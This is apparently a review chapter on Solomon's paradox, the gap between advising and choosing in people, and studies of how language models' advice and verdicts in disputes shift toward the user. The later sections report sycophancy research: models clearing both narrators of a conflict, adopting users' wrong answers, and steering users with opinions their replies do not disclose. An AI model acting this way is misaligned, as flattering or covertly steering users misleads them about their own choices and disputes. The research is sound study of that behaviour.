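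In a further experiment with 399 participants, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022) found the same asymmetry. They reported in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon’s Paradox* that differences in positive mood and in self-transcendence, meaning concern with things beyond oneself, statistically explained it. The 2012 experiments found no effect on mood, but they compared distanced with immersed thinking about one's own concerns. People may feel less positive when thinking about their own quarrel than about a friend's, even if taking a distanced perspective on their own does not improve their mood.

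Culture could matter because people differ in how sharply they separate themselves from those close to them. Grossmann and Kross excluded people who identified as Asian from Study 3, partly because earlier work suggested that some Asian groups habitually take a distanced view of themselves. Across the studies Lin and colleagues combined, the average effect was 0.40 in Western samples and 0.26 in Eastern ones, but the difference was not significant. Among Chinese participants, the effect was larger in those who saw themselves as independent of others (0.45) than in those who saw themselves as interdependent with them (0.18).

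Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, compared the United States and China directly. In their first study, 239 Americans averaged 3.58 for their own conflicts and 3.74 for a friend's, while 230 Chinese participants averaged 3.92 and 3.97. The difference was significant only among the Americans, but its size did not differ significantly between the two countries (*p* = .33). The Americans were also 14 years older on average, so the samples differed in more than nationality.

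In another of their experiments, Chinese adults who had just recalled an ordinary event showed no paradox. Those who had recalled an experience of awe, such as seeing a magnificent landscape, scored 4.16 for a friend's conflict and 3.97 for their own. Awe raised scores only for the friend's conflict. This is puzzling because Cheng and colleagues describe awe as an emotion that draws attention away from the self. If self-absorption causes Solomon's paradox, awe should have helped people most with their own conflicts.

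People seem to report wiser reasoning about other people's conflicts than about their own, at least in American samples, but the effect is probably modest. The original infidelity experiment is a poor guide to the effect's usual size.

### Practicing for a month

The experiments described so far measured people while they were following an instruction or just after. Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues used diary experiments to test whether practice would change how people reason when nobody tells them to step back. These experiments are the closest human counterpart to training a language model, because developers also want a behavior to persist without a special prompt.

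In the first experiment, 149 people in Canada, more than half of them students, kept a diary for four weeks. Each day, they used a computer program to report whether they had experienced any of several kinds of social event, such as an argument or a celebration. The program selected one, giving preference to unpleasant events, and participants described it and their thoughts about it. The training group used their own names and third-person pronouns, while the control group used "I" and "me". On the seventh day of each week, everyone could write however they liked.

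A week before the diaries began and a week after they ended, participants came to a laboratory and recalled a recent conflict or irritating interaction. They reflected on it for at least 30 seconds, then wrote down their thoughts. The researchers gave no instructions about pronouns. Two raters scored the essays without knowing who had received the training. The test measured how people reasoned about a conflict they had not practiced on, without a reminder to distance themselves.

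Participants completed only about nine training entries on average, partly because some days had no suitable event. Of the 149 participants, 120 attended the final session.

Scores in the training group rose by 0.13 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.02 in the control group, a significant difference (*p* = .007). The training group improved in humility, in considering others' perspectives and in seeking a resolution, but not in expecting change or seeking compromise. At the final session, however, it did not score significantly higher than the control group (*p* = .32). It appears to have started slightly behind and finished slightly ahead, so some of the improvement may have been a return toward the average after a chance low start.

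In the second experiment, which was larger and shorter, 406 American and Canadian adults recruited online kept diaries for a week. A third group received no instructions about pronouns, to check whether telling people to write "I" made their reasoning worse than usual. Participants took the final test one day after the last diary entry. Scores rose by 0.31 in the third-person group, 0.16 in the first-person group and 0.13 in the group without instructions. The two control groups improved by almost the same amount, so writing "I" does not seem to have done any harm.

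This time, the third-person group ended with significantly higher scores than each control group (*p* = .045 for both comparisons). Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues describe the effects of the training as small to moderate, with correlations from about .12 to .27. The comparisons between groups at the end of the second experiment gave a correlation of only .08, so the assigned perspective accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores. The control groups' gains were about half as large as the third-person group's. Because everyone kept a diary, the experiment can't separate the benefit of writing one from the effect of taking the test a second time.

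The gain carried over to untrained reflection, but it was small. The researchers tested it only a week after the longer training and a day after the shorter one. They registered their predictions in advance, except in the first experiment, where they did so after data collection had begun but before scoring the essays. They also say that others must replicate the results before anyone can be confident in them.

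It is less clear what people carried over from the training. On the free-writing days of the first experiment, third-person references made up 16% of the training group's references to themselves, compared with 6% in the control group. In the final laboratory session, nobody used the third person at all, though Grossmann and colleagues point out that the recall exercise steered people toward describing the event in the first person. The training group shifted somewhat from "I" and "me" toward "we" and "us", but that shift statistically accounted for only about 14% of its improvement in wise reasoning. Writing in the third person may have taught participants to ask better questions about a conflict, even if they did not keep writing that way.

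Referring to oneself in the third person does not always have this effect. Grossmann and colleagues caution that people can also use their own names to promote themselves in public. They expected this use to be less helpful, and an additional experiment supported that expectation. The diary writers had no audience to impress and were instructed to ask why they felt or behaved as they did.

A supplementary result from the first experiment comes closer to a test of accuracy than scores for humility or compromise do, because it compares people's forecasts with what they later felt. Training and growth in wise reasoning were associated with more accurate predictions of how people would feel toward someone close to them during a disagreement.

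Neither experiment had participants reason about a friend's conflict, so neither tested whether training reduces Solomon's paradox. Practice may have improved their reasoning about friends' conflicts as much as about their own, as distancing appears to have done among the adults in 2014. If so, they became slightly wiser about everyone's problems but were still wiser about other people's than their own.

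## Advising and deciding, in people and in models

Wise-reasoning scores measure how people think about a problem, while research on advice compares what people recommend with what they would do in the same position. Their recommendations and choices often differ. For example, A's friend may tell A to confront B about the dishes, despite having avoided the same conversation with their own roommate for a year.

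### Idealistic advice and practical choices

*Idealistic Advice and Pragmatic Choice* (Danziger, Montal and Barkan, 2012) reports six studies of decisions that set principles or dreams against practical concerns. One study used a real request. In it, 83 students each played an online guessing game with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Partway through, the partner mentioned a doctoral student who needed unpaid volunteers for an experiment. The partner asked some participants whether they would volunteer, and asked others whether she herself should.

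Everyone who gave advice recommended volunteering, but only 36% of those deciding for themselves agreed to volunteer. When the experiment was to take place the following week, advisers recommended an average of 44 minutes of help, while choosers offered 6. When it was three months away and would probably never happen, choosers offered 27 minutes, while the advisers' average hardly changed, at 39.

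The gap was smaller in hypothetical cases. In one, 115 students picked a partner for a class assignment. Ben finishes on time but doesn't always make people comfortable sharing their views, while Adam makes people comfortable but doesn't always finish on time. Of those choosing for themselves, 52% picked Adam, compared with 76% of those advising a fellow student. In another study, participants considered a biology graduate who could take a well-paid job or pursue an old dream of going to medical school. Participants chose medical school 43% of the time and recommended it 69% of the time.

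Advisers also pay attention to what the other person wants. When Danziger and colleagues told a new group of advisers that the student preferred Adam, 70% recommended him. When the student preferred Ben, 50% still recommended Adam. The student's preference changed the share recommending Adam by 20 percentage points, calculated the same way as the ownership gap. Advisers were also much more likely to urge careful thought about the other candidate when they disagreed with the student (9.0 on a ten-point scale) than when they agreed (5.4).

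### Patients, parents and doctors

In medicine, the gap between advising and deciding can affect whether patients survive. In *A matter of perspective*, Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues (2006) asked 2,399 members of the public to imagine themselves in one of four roles and consider two treatments, a vaccine against a deadly flu and chemotherapy for a slow-growing cancer. Both treatments lowered the overall risk, but many people show omission bias, preferring a larger risk from doing nothing to a smaller risk from acting. The table gives the share of participants in each role who favored treatment.

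| Imagined role | Vaccine | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 48% | 60% |
| Parent deciding for a child | 57% | 72% |
| Physician treating one patient | 73% | 68% |
| Medical director writing guidelines | 63% | 68% |

People were least willing to choose treatment when deciding for themselves. The parents had as much reason to care about the outcome as the patients did, but still chose treatment more often.

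Real doctors show a similar pattern. Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011), in *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, surveyed US primary care physicians and randomly assigned them to imagine being the patient or to recommend a treatment to one. In both scenarios, one option had a higher death rate but spared people unpleasant side effects. In the colon cancer scenario, 37.8% of doctors would choose that option, a surgery, for themselves, while 24.5% would recommend it (*n* = 242, *p* = .03). In the avian flu scenario, the figures were 62.9% and 48.5% (*n* = 698, *p* < .001).

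Giving advice doesn't always make people favor treatment more. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* asked about an intensive cancer therapy with a 1% chance of helping. Among healthy members of the public, 10% would accept it and 21% would recommend it. Among physicians, 7% would accept it but only 3% would recommend it. Perhaps the physicians better understood what the therapy would put a patient through.

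### Why advice and choice differ

One explanation is that advisers consider fewer factors. In Kray and Gonzalez's (1999) study of career and course decisions, as Danziger and colleagues describe it, choosers took in more information and weighed it more evenly, while advisers tended to judge the options by whichever attribute seemed most important. Suppose one job scores 9 out of 10 for fulfillment and 4 for salary, while another scores 7 and 8. Someone who weighs fulfillment and salary equally prefers the second job, which averages 7.5 to the first job's 6.5. An adviser who compares fulfillment first, and looks at salary only to break a tie, recommends the first job. Advisers in the 1999 study seem to have leaned toward the more fulfilling careers.

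Danziger and colleagues explain the difference with construal level theory, arguing that advisers think about a problem more abstractly because it isn't theirs. They had some advisers first answer questions about *how* to stay healthy, which was meant to make them think concretely. Only 45% of this group recommended medical school, close to the 43% of choosers who picked it. But the theory has done badly in large replications, and several of the tests supporting it here were only just significant, so the gap between advice and choice is better established than this explanation of it.

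A simpler experiment with the same dilemma is easier to interpret. Some advisers closed their eyes and imagined what they would do in the graduate's place, while others imagined what they would advise. Afterward, 54% of those who imagined their own choice recommended medical school, compared with 75% of those who imagined their advice (*p* = .045). The difference suggests that advisers don't usually ask themselves what they would do.

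Researchers disagree about whether advisers are less prone to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Williams (2021) argues in *Advice*, a law review article, that people who give advice largely escape it. *Who's been framed* similarly reports that framing affects people less when they gamble with someone else's money. Dana and Cain (2015) conclude the opposite in *Advice versus choice*, citing a meta-analysis of 18 studies in which people were more cautious for others than for themselves, but only when the other person could lose something. They suggest that we feel other people's losses more keenly than their gains.

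*Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others*, a 2019 meta-analysis, found no overall difference between the risks people take for themselves and for others, though a larger difference in one direction should have shown up there. The results varied with the kind of decision. People took slightly more risk for themselves in medicine and more risk for someone else in relationships, where the effect was medium-sized. With money there was no clear difference. It is hard to see how a general change in loss aversion could produce opposite results in medicine and relationships.

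Accountability fits this pattern better. Dana and Cain point out that people blame advisers for losses more than they credit them for gains, and that hardly anyone gets blamed for being too careful with another person's health. People admire the risk of asking someone on a date, so advisers recommend it more readily than they take it. A's friend has little to lose by recommending a frank talk with B, and sounds brave for doing so. Advisers may think this way even when the other person will never find out who advised them, because they still imagine being judged. Dana and Cain suggest testing this with secret choices whose effects the recipient could not trace to anyone.

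Advisers may also not know what the other person likes. Someone choosing a job knows how much they would mind a long commute, but an adviser has to guess. In a later study, Kray (2000) suggested that advisers fill this gap by recommending what they think most people would prefer. Fear is also hard for an adviser to see. In studies of whether to ask someone out, anxiety and the threat to self-esteem influenced people's own choices but not their advice.

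### When the adviser does better

Self-distancing has been tested on problems that have a right answer. In one riddle, a prisoner escapes from a tower with a rope half as long as he needs by dividing it in half and tying the two parts together. The solution is that he splits the rope lengthwise. Williams cites an experiment in which fewer than half of the participants solved the riddle when they imagined themselves in the tower, but two-thirds solved it when they imagined somebody else there.

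Advisers also do better when temptation is the obstacle. Three-year-olds recommend that another child wait for a bigger treat, then fail to wait themselves. When adults choose between a small immediate reward and a larger later one, they are less impulsive for a stranger than for themselves and come closer to maximizing the reward.

This advantage doesn't extend to every bias. The experiments in *They don’t Know Better than I do* rewarded people for correct answers, yet participants relied too heavily on information they had gathered themselves. Asking participants to instruct somebody else made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to reduce the bias.

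The colon cancer case is a good test because one option is better for almost everyone. With one surgery, 20% of patients die. With the other, 16% die and another 4% survive with a complication such as chronic diarrhea or a colostomy. The only difference is that four in every hundred patients live with a complication instead of dying, so anyone who prefers that to death should choose the second surgery. The doctors' advice was therefore better than their own choices.

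It is much harder to say that about the flu scenario. The treatment would halve the rate of harm from the virus, but it would kill 1% of patients and permanently paralyze another 4%. A doctor who fears paralysis more than death makes no mistake by refusing the treatment, and a patient might feel the same. Ubel and colleagues warn that their results don't show that doctors always decide better for others.

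An adviser is at a disadvantage when the question is what a particular person wants. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, participants were more willing to accept life-prolonging treatment for their partner than for themselves, even when it could reduce quality of life. People who decide for an incapacitated patient are usually supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. If both partners have these preferences, each could choose more treatment for the other than the other would want.

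Danziger's volunteers differ from the earlier cases because there is no correct number of minutes to give a stranger. The advisers may have seen that helping was worthwhile, while the choosers were a little selfish. Or the choosers may have remembered an essay due that week, while the advisers were recommending 44 minutes of someone else's time.

Dana and Cain propose that people ask an adviser "What would you do?" instead of "What should I do?", which they hope will relieve the adviser of the pressure to be cautious. That seems sensible when the adviser has similar tastes and is worried about blame. But in the colon cancer case, asking this way would have led more doctors to name the surgery with the higher death rate.

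### What models advise on contested questions

A chatbot gives advice but has no life of its own to make choices about. Researchers can still ask for its opinion and then see how much that opinion affects its advice. In *Advising or Convincing*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) did this with six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 220 questions on which reasonable people disagree, covering public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software engineering and how much authority AI should have.

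For each question, Pradhan and colleagues first made the model choose between two opposing answers six times to see which it favored. They then raised the question in new conversations. In the advocacy version, they asked for the best argument for one side. In the hypothetical version, the user asked a general question, such as whether it is acceptable to stand up as soon as a plane lands, and leaned toward one answer. In the advice version, the user's own plane had just landed and the user was deciding whether to stand.

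Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that supported the side the model had favored. Call the score *s*₁ when the user leaned toward that side and *s*₂ when the user leaned against it. Two numbers then summarize the model's behavior:

*m* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 and *d* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/2.

The component *m* is the influence of the model's own opinion, and *d* is the influence of what the user said. If a model scores +3 when the user agrees with it and −1 when the user disagrees, *m* is 1 and *d* is 2. A model that always took the user's side as strongly as possible would have *m* = 0 and *d* = 4. Danziger's advisers had something like both components, since they generally preferred Adam but also moved toward the student's preference.

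All six models could argue for either side. In the advocacy version, *d* averaged 3.87 and *m* was close to zero. In the hypothetical version, every model followed the user less and its own opinion more. In the advice version, where the user actually had to decide, the weight on the user's preference, *d*, fell by another half a point on average, while *m* stayed about the same. Pradhan and colleagues suspect that the models respond to the higher stakes. The model is an adviser in both versions, though, so this difference isn't the human gap between advice and choice.

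The models pushed their own views least on public policy, but even there they differed widely in how they treated users. GPT, Ministral and Qwen mostly followed the user. Grok tended to push its own view, while Claude Sonnet and Muse reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. Sonnet and Muse probably did so for different reasons, because when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Since every model could argue both sides on request, Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training rather than ability. Researchers can't tell from testing finished models which part of the training was responsible, or whether the developers intended the result.

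Models also steered users without saying so. In the hypothetical version, 46% of replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly when the model favored the other side, compared with 16% when it agreed with the user. Human advisers do something similar when they urge a second look mainly at the option they prefer. But Danziger's advisers had also stated their recommendation, whereas 85% of the models' critical replies presented no view as the model's own.

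That figure reflects how replies are worded and doesn't establish that the model is being candid. In the advocacy version, 99% of replies presented a view as the model's own, although the researchers had assigned it. A low score means users aren't told about an opinion that may be shaping the advice.

Pradhan and colleagues found better evidence that such an opinion exists inside the model. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to detect whether the user's lean matched the side the model had favored. Ministral followed users' politics almost perfectly, yet on policy questions a probe could identify the model's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. The researchers also shifted the internal activity along the direction associated with agreement or disagreement, which reversed the advice in two of the three models they could test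 this way. A model can thus have an opinion that its replies don't show, and that opinion can affect its advice under other conditions.

### What a model says it would do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes closer to comparing a model's principles with its choices. In its prompts, someone sees a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes range from minor to critical, so an assault might be a shove in a hallway or a beating that breaks bones. Each prompt ends with one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or "Do you report it in that situation?" There were 432 prompts for each question, or 1,296 in all, and the researchers ran each one three times on six models.

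The models nearly always favored reporting the crime when asked what was right, with median rates above 90%. They expected people to report much less often, especially when the crime was minor or the witness had a close relationship with the culprit. Their answers about what they would do themselves were closer to what they called right than to what they expected of people. In one burglary case, o3-mini said that it was right to report a best friend because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act, but predicted that loyalty would keep people from doing so.

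Expecting people to protect their friends is consistent with thinking that they shouldn't, though the researchers call this an inconsistency and worry that models apply rigid rules while ignoring the social understanding they evidently have. We also don't know how accurate the predictions were, because the human check, which used four annotators and 80 scenarios, asked whether each crime *should* be reported, not whether people would report it.

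Some psychologists think that people look to what others do when making their own choices, and to what others approve of when giving advice. If that is right, a model asked "Do you report it?" answers much as a human adviser would. The prompt encourages this by making the witness "someone" and the culprit *their* best friend, so the model doesn't risk losing a friend of its own by reporting.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a gap between what a model decides and what it advises, in the opposite direction from the human gap. Participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant. When asked to make the decision itself, the model gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversations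 where it suggested an amount to donate, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested.

Danziger's participants recommended more generosity than they practiced, while the model recommended much less than it "gave". Telling the model that it was an adviser wasn't enough to cause the change, because it still gave everything away when the researchers asked it directly in that role. Maier and colleagues think it adapted to the people it was talking to. It affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The model's answers to direct questions predicted its advice poorly. Final donations did not differ significantly between people who had talked to the model, to a person or to nobody.

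The comparison with people is also limited because a model has no use for the £97, whereas a person who gives it away can't spend it. The model also lacks much of what separates choosers from advisers in the human studies, including the lost evening, the fear of a colostomy and the embarrassment of being turned down. Many of those studies used imagined choices too, but their participants had bodies and evenings of their own to think about.

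When a chatbot says what it would do, it is giving another answer, and the framing of the question may affect that answer as it affects any other. The closest thing a model has to a choice is an action it takes as an agent, with access to tools such as email. A researcher could give an agent evidence of a friend's fraud and see whether it sends a report, then compare this with its answer to "Do you report it?" If it sent the report, the friend could lose a job and the witness a friendship, but the model would lose nothing. So even if its actions matched its words perfectly, that wouldn't mean it had resisted the pressures that make people's choices differ from their advice.

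## How models' verdicts change with whose story or opinion it is

People who ask a chatbot to settle a quarrel are often part of it. Christian and Mazor ran the cleanest test of whether this affects the verdict, using 60 disputes, including one about roommates and dirty dishes.

### Sixty disputes with both sides told

The disputes fall into 15 categories and include overhanging trees, loans, inheritances and child custody. Each dispute has two accounts of the same facts, one from each party's point of view. The user can be on either side, and the accounts can appear in either order, which makes 240 prompts in total. Christian and Mazor gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

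Instead of counting answers, they looked at the numbers behind them. Before a model produces a token, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit, and a formula converts these scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two tokens:

logit("You") − logit("Them") = ln [P("You") / P("Them")].

If the difference is 0, the two answers are equally likely. Each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a difference of 5 means odds of roughly 150 to 1.

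Switching the labels changed support for a given party by an average of 16.10 logits in Qwen and 9.34 in GPT-4.1. Each gap compares a prompt in which A is the user with one in which B is, so the average lean toward the user in a single prompt is half as large, 8.05 logits for Qwen and 4.67 for GPT-4.1. These correspond to odds of about 3,100 to 1 and 107 to 1 in the user's favor. The hypothetical model that illustrated the ownership gap earlier has a gap of only 2.1 logits.

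A large gap in logits doesn't always change the verdict. A model that goes from 99.9% to 99.99999% sure of A moves by about 9 logits but still sides with A. Let *m* be the model's support for A in logits, averaged over the two labelings, and let *g* be the gap between them. Support for A is then *m* + *g*/2 when A is the user and *m* − *g*/2 when B is, so the verdict flips only if *m* lies between −*g*/2 and *g*/2. At GPT-4.1's average gap, the model would have to favor one party on the merits by more than 107 to 1 for that party to win under both labelings.

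Qwen leaned toward the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 was less predictable. It leaned against the user in a minority of disputes, and its gaps had a standard deviation of about 8 logits.

The answer format may inflate these figures. The user's side is always "You", so a model that produces the word "You" more readily than "Them" would show a gap without favoring either side. That can't be the whole explanation for GPT-4.1, which sometimes leaned the other way and turned against users on average when told not to be sycophantic. Labeling the parties with letters and stating in the prompt which one is the user would separate a preference for the user from a preference for the word. Another limitation would make some of GPT-4.1's gaps look smaller than they are. OpenAI reveals probabilities only for the 20 likeliest tokens, and when an answer was missing from that list, the researchers gave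 it the probability of the twentieth.

### Retelling the same story

Real users seldom include the other party's account. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) studied stories with a single narrator, using 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in several ways. Four other models then blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or declined to give a verdict.

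Surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, since the models gave a different verdict on 4% to 13% of posts when given the identical text again. Changes in point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts, well above that range.

Ownership explains at most part of the difference. The 24.3% is an average across two kinds of rewrite. One retold the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", and changed 27.3% of verdicts. The other stayed in the first person but removed the forum's jargon, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" This changed 21.3%. The third-person rewrites therefore changed verdicts only about 6 percentage points more often than rewording alone. The instructions to the models also varied with the story's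 format, which could account for some of the changed verdicts.

The point-of-view rewrites made models less likely to blame either party alone and more likely to blame everyone or no one. This pattern doesn't fit simple favoritism either. If models side with narrators because the narrator is the user, they should blame that person more when the rewrite turns the narrator into "the main person".

The models blamed narrators more often when the narrators defended themselves. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, sentences like this raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points,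 and saying that other people had criticized the narrator raised it by 4.3. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defense as suspicious.

The form of the request affected verdicts more than any rewrite did. In a balanced sample of posts, models that had to pick a verdict before explaining it blamed the narrator alone 38.2% of the time. When they received only the post and could reply freely, this fell to 9.2%, and 21.0% of replies gave no clear verdict. Another model sorted the free replies into categories. Two people who checked a sample agreed with each other on 66% of the exact categories, and on 89% when asked only whether the reply implicated the narrator. Sorting errors alone can't explain so large a drop. Tests that force a model to choose may therefore overstate how often users are told they were wrong.

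### The same conflict from each side

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models side with whoever is telling the story. They took 1,591 posts from the same forum in which readers had judged the narrator not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the point of view of the person in the wrong. In one version of a story, a 15-year-old is angry at a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a much-needed night out. Each of 11 models had to answer either "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole).

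On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of conflicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22%, GPT-4o in 40% and Llama 3 8B in 68%.

These rates translate into the ownership gap if "NTA" counts as siding with the narrator and "YTA" as siding with the other person. A pair in which the model clears both narrators has a gap of 1. A pair in which it condemns both has a gap of −1, and a pair in which it backs the same person twice has a gap of 0. So the average gap is

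(share of pairs with both cleared) − (share of pairs with both condemned),

and 48% is the most it could be.

Two verdicts of "NTA" contradict each other only if exactly one person was at fault. A model that thinks nobody did anything wrong has to answer "NTA" to both narrators, because the test has no "no one at fault" option. The forum's readers picked a side in these conflicts, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models often answer "no one at fault" when that option is available.

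The two versions may also contain different evidence. The model sees only one account at a time, so it could clear both narrators even if it doesn't favor the user. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a short research project by Wang, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Excluding those posts lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. The rate was still substantial, so lost details explain part of the result but not most of it.

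ELEPHANT also found that models offered emotional validation in 72% of replies to ordinary requests for advice, compared with 22% for people. This difference concerns tone rather than verdicts, so it is not further evidence that models take the user's side. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, took human comments that told a poster they were in the wrong and had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite them to engage more thoughtfully with the poster's view. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, yet scored much higher on measures of social sycophancy, including ELEPHANT's. People also rated the more receptive comments 1.5 points better on a seven-point scale. The 48% figure is better evidence about verdicts than the validation scores, because it depends only on what the model decided.

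Counting explicit agreement can also miss favoritism. Cheng (2025) gives the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong". If a model replies that the user did nothing wrong, it contradicts their stated opinion but tells them what they probably hoped to hear. Comparing a model's responses to both sides of a conflict catches this, because researchers don't have to guess which answer the user wants.

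### Opinions and exam questions

Quarrels rarely have an agreed answer, so some researchers use claims instead. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the UK AI Security Institute, starts with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether pasta is better al dente. The group rewrote each question as a plain statement, a belief and a conviction, with the beliefs and convictions in two voices, "I believe" and "the user believes". They also added a negated version of each statement, belief and conviction, making 11 versions of each item including the original question. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all of them, and two models graded the replies from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and similar faults.

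Questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while the other versions scored higher by 24% of the scale. Sycophancy also rose with certainty, from statements to beliefs to convictions. The gap between questions and assertions is partly a matter of definition, because a user who asks whether al dente is better hasn't given the model an opinion to agree with. The increase from belief to conviction is more informative, since both contain an opinion, but it was much smaller than the increase from statement to belief.

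Stating an opinion with "I" produced more sycophancy than stating it with "the user", with estimates of 0.88 and 0.66 log-odds in the statistical model. That difference of 0.22 multiplies the odds of a higher score by about 1.25, while the difference of 3.52 between questions and assertions multiplies them by about 34. The small effect makes sense because "the user believes", like Petra's use of her own name, changes the grammatical person but not whose opinion it is.

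*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also varied whose opinion it was. It tested seven models with roughly seven billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. When a user said "I believe the right answer is B", and B was wrong, the models chose B 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. In another comparison, the person giving the wrong answer, such as a professor, was either the user ("I am a professor… and I believe") or somebody else ("A professor… and they believe"). Across all levels of expertise, agreement with the wrong answer was on average 13.6% higher in the first person, and all seven models showed the difference.

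The models followed beginners almost as readily as experts, with differences of at most 4.4% in any one model. If they had been treating the user's opinion as evidence, they should have given a professor's more weight than a beginner's. The models were small, and some were weak at the questions to begin with, so they may often have just copied the letter the user mentioned. But copying alone would not explain the effect of the pronoun, because the wrong letter appears in both versions.

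### Whether newer models do it less

Some newer models are less sycophantic than GPT-4o. In ELEPHANT, GPT-5 told both narrators of a conflict that they weren't at fault about half as often as GPT-4o did. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed much less sycophancy than GPT-4o in *Ask Don't Tell*, though the same two models did the grading.

Klem and Peters (2026) report less encouraging results in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. In their November 2026 study, they tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,000 of ELEPHANT's pairs, using both each model's programming interface for software developers and its website for ordinary users. Through the programming interface, DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82.3% of conflicts, compared with 65% for the older DeepSeek V3 on the full set.

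On DeepSeek's website, the rate was 43.0%. The other companies' models, by contrast, cleared both narrators more often on their websites, by 24.2 percentage points in ChatGPT's case. Random variation probably doesn't explain these differences, because Klem and Peters asked the websites everything three times, and 91.4% of pairs received the same classification each time. Websites often add hidden instructions or other layers around a model, but the study can't show which of these made the difference. Klem and Peters also cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies had tested models mainly through the programming interface, so most published rates may not describe the versions the public uses.

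Letting a model reason at length before answering may make it favor the narrator less. In Wang's audit, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 cleared both narrators in 49% of conflicts, compared with 66% for V3. But reasoning models can still give unstable answers. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four of them, rearranging the instructions changed about 19% of verdicts.

In their advice experiments, Pradhan and colleagues found that users' opinions still influence some of the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. Isley and colleagues found that asking models to be more receptive can also make them more deferential, unless they settle on their own judgment first.

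The effect has shrunk from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but it has not shrunk across the industry. Rates for different generations are hard to compare because the tests, settings and ways of accessing the models vary. The strongest design includes both accounts in every prompt, but it has results only for GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. Repeating it on current models would settle more than testing another set of one-sided stories.

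### Why models favor the user

The usual explanation is that people reward agreement. Cheng and colleagues tested this in preference-training datasets by comparing the responses raters preferred with those they rejected. For requests for advice, 38% of preferred responses validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of rejected ones. Preferred responses were also more often indirect (58% versus 54%). The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing of the situation.

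Those differences are small, but training can magnify them. Dubois and colleagues cite a proof by Shapira and colleagues that reinforcement learning from human feedback increases sycophancy when endorsing the user's beliefs goes along with higher reward. The arithmetic is simple in an idealized case. Suppose every reply that sides with the user earns Δ more reward than every reply that doesn't. Developers usually also penalize a model for drifting from its original behavior, with a strength β. At the best trade-off between the two,

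new odds of siding with the user = old odds × *e*^(Δ/β).

If the model starts at even odds, with Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the odds that it sides with the user rise by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. It then sides with the user 88% of the time. A slight preference among raters could therefore produce a strong tendency to side with the user.

The datasets, however, provide more evidence about tone than about verdicts. Raters who like to hear that their frustration is understandable may not need to hear that the roommate is to blame. To link preference training to the ownership gap, researchers would need to check whether raters on both sides of a dispute prefer the reply that favors their own side.

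Preference training also can't be the only cause. Two of the seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, OPT and Pythia, had only been pretrained, and they also followed users' wrong answers. This fits Yang and colleagues' argument that most sycophancy is in place before preference training begins. Models could learn it directly from internet text. On the forum posts, the models most often blamed the other party (55.6%), in line with the forum's tendency to clear the people who post there. A model trained on many such threads may have learned that "NTA" is the likely reply to almost any story that begins "AITA". It would then clear both the teenager and the mother without any training to please them.

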